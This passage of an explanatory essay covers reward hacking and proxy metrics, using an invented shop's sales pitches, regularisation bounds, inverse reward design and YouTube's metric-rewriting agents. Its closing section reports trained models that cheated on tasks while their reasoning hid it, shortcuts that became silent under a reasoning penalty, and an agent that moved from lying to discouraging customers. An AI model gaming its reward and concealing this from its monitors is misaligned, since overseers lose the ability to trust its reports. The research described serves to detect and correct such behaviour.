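| Pitch, per 1,000 browsers | Purchases | Returns | Return rate | Purchases − returns | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, teasing | 6 | 1 | 17% | 5 | $180 |
| P2, overstated | 12 | 6 | 50% | 6 | $120 |
| P3, accurate | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 7 | $260 |
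| P4, false deadline | 40 | 24 | 60% | 16 | $160 |

The penalty selected the right pitch until P4 appeared. A 20% limit on the return rate rejects both P2 and P4, but it would also reject a pitch with 20 purchases and 5 returns, which would earn $500.

A penalty with λ = 1.5 would get all of these cases right, because the shop's net margin is exactly $40 × (purchases − 1.5 × returns). Penalties therefore suit costs that an owner can price. A limit makes more sense for something like a false safety claim, which an owner would not accept at any volume of sales.

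A limit on the overall return rate can miss a high return rate in one part of the audience. Suppose 20% of the shop's visitors are browsers, who see P2, and the rest are informed buyers, who see P3. Per 1,000 visitors, the shop makes 18.4 sales and takes back 2, a return rate of 11%. This is well within the shop's limit, even though browsers return half of what they buy. A separate limit for each segment would catch the problem if the shop could tell the segments apart.

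Noise is also a problem, because a guardrail that blocks only statistically significant harm will let almost any change through in a small test. If 4% of orders normally come back, a shop needs about 5,300 orders per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%. A stricter rule would launch a change only if the test could rule out such a rise, but it would also reject many harmless changes.

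Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the right limits. Meta's system for balancing housing adverts supports their objection, because it met a threshold that could exclude most impressions. Budget splits are a simpler constraint, on money instead of outcomes, and they also failed to produce the balance the state agency wanted when prices differed between men and women.

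### Holding the optimiser back

An owner can also keep the flawed metric and optimise it less. The simplest way is *early stopping*, as when AdLlama's developers went back to an earlier saved version after the later ones became repetitive. It works if true quality rises before it falls and someone measures it well enough to notice the peak. In Wahi's model of five outputs, early stopping would help with proxy A, which is best at around eight outputs, but not with proxy B, which does harm from the start.

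Laidlaw and colleagues explain which proxies can be corrected this way. They start from a *base policy*, the behaviour that the owner already uses and trusts, such as the current sales agent's. A proxy qualifies if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

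For qualifying proxies they prove a guarantee. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how far the system's output probabilities have moved. For a system that picks among fixed outputs, it is the sum of (new probability)² ÷ (old probability), minus 1. Its square root is the most that the proxy's errors could have added to the average proxy score. The part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a system can raise that part's average only by shifting probability towards outputs where it is high.

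Proxy A in Wahi's model has r = 0.93, so the guarantee applies to it.

| Outputs generated | χ² | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 2.95 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The bound guarantees a real improvement over the base policy with up to eight outputs but not with 100, where the actual value has fallen below the base policy's. Proxy B's correlation with true value is −0.43, so it does not meet this definition of a proxy and the guarantee does not apply to it.

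The usual KL penalty limits rare outputs less strongly than a χ² penalty does. When the system picks the best of 100, the most overrated output rises from 0.5% to 39% of what it produces. This increase accounts for 31 of the 40 units of χ², but only about half of the KL divergence. The same difference explains Kwa and colleagues' result that a system can exploit rare extreme scores with little KL divergence.

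Laidlaw and colleagues also change what has to stay similar between the old and new policies. Language model training usually compares the choices the two would make at each step. Their method compares the situations each policy ends up in, as well as its actions. If a sales agent starts calling back customers who have refused, its wording in each conversation may stay the same, but it now spends much of its time with people who have said no. Comparing situations captures all those extra calls, which a comparison of individual choices would count as one small change.

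The method was tested in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on a learned reward. In all of these environments, a penalty based on comparing situations gave a higher true reward than one based on comparing choices. In some of them, no setting of the choice-based penalty both prevented hacking and allowed much improvement. The χ² version was also less sensitive to penalty strength than the KL version.

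The guarantee depends on knowing r, which an owner has to estimate from a sample of ordinary behaviour. A small sample can easily miss the rare outputs that proxy A overrates, and the owner will then estimate r at almost exactly 1 and conclude that the system needs hardly any restraint. The guarantee also compares two policies in the same environment. If a campaign brings in new kinds of customers, the correlation measured on the old ones may no longer hold, even if the agent has not changed. Staying close to a base policy also limits how far the system can improve on it, so this remedy suits a firm with a sound sales script better than one trying to replace a bad one.

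### Treating the metric as evidence

All these remedies assume that the system takes its metric literally. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the system treats the stated metric as a clue to what its designer wanted. The designer chose the metric with certain situations in mind, and it probably produced good behaviour there. In other situations, the metric says little. By Bayes' rule,

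P(objective | metric) ∝ P(objective) × P(metric | objective),

where the last term is larger the better the metric would have served that objective in the situations the designer expected.

Suppose the invented shop's owner chose purchases over clicks before the overstated pitch became available, when the only pitches were the teaser and the accurate one. The system considers two objectives equally likely: the owner values every sale at $40, even if the customer returns the product, or the owner values net margin. Among browsers, choosing by purchases would have selected the accurate pitch, and choosing by clicks the teaser. The accurate pitch would have been worth $80 more per 1,000 people under either objective, so the system cannot tell from the owner's choice which objective is right.

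| Pitch, per 1,000 browsers | Value if every sale counts | Value if net margin counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2, overstated | $480 | $120 | $300 |
| P3, accurate | $320 | $260 | $290 |

A system that maximised purchases would use P2. One that accounted for its uncertainty but maximised the average would still use P2, by a narrow margin. It would choose P3 only if it were also cautious, for example by picking the pitch with the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise paired their inference with risk-averse planning. Asking the owner would be better still. With an answer, the system could expect an average of $370 per 1,000 browsers (the mean of $480 and $260), $70 more than without it.

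This correction is difficult because the system needs a list of possible objectives that includes the right one, a record of the situations the designer had in mind, and a way to compare the chosen metric with every metric the designer might have chosen. In a large system, that comparison takes a great deal of computation.

The idea remains more a line of research than a standard tool. Laidlaw and colleagues mention it in a single clause, alongside later work that infers the true reward from context and human feedback, but their own method keeps the policy close to a base policy. Anca Dragan co-wrote both papers. Advertising platforms still optimise for the goal exactly as entered. A language model that prompts its owner to clarify whether returned sales count is closer to the proposal, though it does not explicitly perform this kind of calculation.

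### Agents that rewrite the metric

A firm can instead accept that every proxy will go stale and keep replacing it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe how language model agents do this at YouTube. They treat the task as two nested problems. In the inner one, a ranking model learns to maximise a proxy reward computed from viewing sessions. In the outer one, the agents search for the configuration Φ, which includes the definition of that reward, that solves

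maximise M(model trained under Φ) subject to G(Φ) ≤ C.

M stands for the north star metrics in live tests, and G for limits such as the cost of training.

An "Offline Agent", built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes changes many times a day. To revise the reward, it queries user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and writes new reward code. It scores each candidate on a separate measure, such as how well the model's predictions match long viewing, because comparing rewards by how well models learn them would favour easy targets. Clicks, for example, always give a lower error than a mixture of clicks and satisfaction. Once a day, an "Online Agent" ranks the candidates, sends the best to live A/B tests and ends the tests of any that have dropped in the ranking. Both agents read a shared journal of past results, so a reward that looked good offline but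 failed with real viewers counts against similar ideas.

| Change to the reward | YouTube-wide metric (95% interval) | Metric for the video page (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New signal of active engagement | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

Engineers had spent several months looking for settings that improved both metrics, and the agents found some in two weeks. The average gain from all the agents' changes, including changes to the model's structure, was larger than the gains from 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months. This is good evidence that agents can improve a proxy when their changes are evaluated in live tests.

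Wang and colleagues leave open who checks whether the live tests pick the right changes. They describe the goal as long-term user satisfaction, which nobody observes directly, and the live tests use "north star business metrics" that the paper does not name. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final results. Between those points, the agents now optimise for the live-test metrics too, and they search much faster than people do, running on the order of 100 experiments a week against 1 to 10. If 100 changes with no effect went to live tests, two or three would show a significant gain by chance. Repeating the winning tests on new users would remove those, but would not help if the metric itself rewarded the wrong thing.

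An agent that reviews its tests every day and drops the weak ones could also have ended YouTube's earlier test of ranking tabloid-style videos lower before the benefit appeared, then recorded the idea in its journal as a failure. The system's guardrails depend partly on a language model following instructions. The Online Agent's prompt tells it to keep a certain metric from rising by more than 1%, but the software does not enforce that limit. Long holdbacks and user surveys outside the agents' control would check the outer metric more reliably.

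### Corrections that hide the fault

Some corrections remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task, as when a sales agent records a sale that never happened.

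Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

That last figure is a share of shortcuts, not of all answers, so it understates the rise in silent shortcuts. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, and the total grew by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while those mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have counted fewer shortcuts and concluded that the penalty was working.

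In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run was small and was not part of any released model, and the 26% is based on features associated with shortcuts, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

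A penalty can make cheating harder to see even when it doesn't target cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports training runs in which open models learned to cheat on tasks. When the training included a KL penalty, the standard way to limit optimisation pressure, the models still cheated, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. One possible explanation is that the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such passages, while the cheating itself earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

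Williams and colleagues met a similar problem when they filtered harmful conversations out of training and the booking agent switched from lying to discouraging the trip. In each case, the correction targeted something the developers could read but left the reward for the underlying behaviour in place. If a seller penalised an agent for writing "this customer will regret buying" in its notes, the agent would probably stop writing the sentence before it stopped making such sales. To check whether the sales had changed too, the seller would need evidence not used in the penalty, such as returns from those customers a month later.
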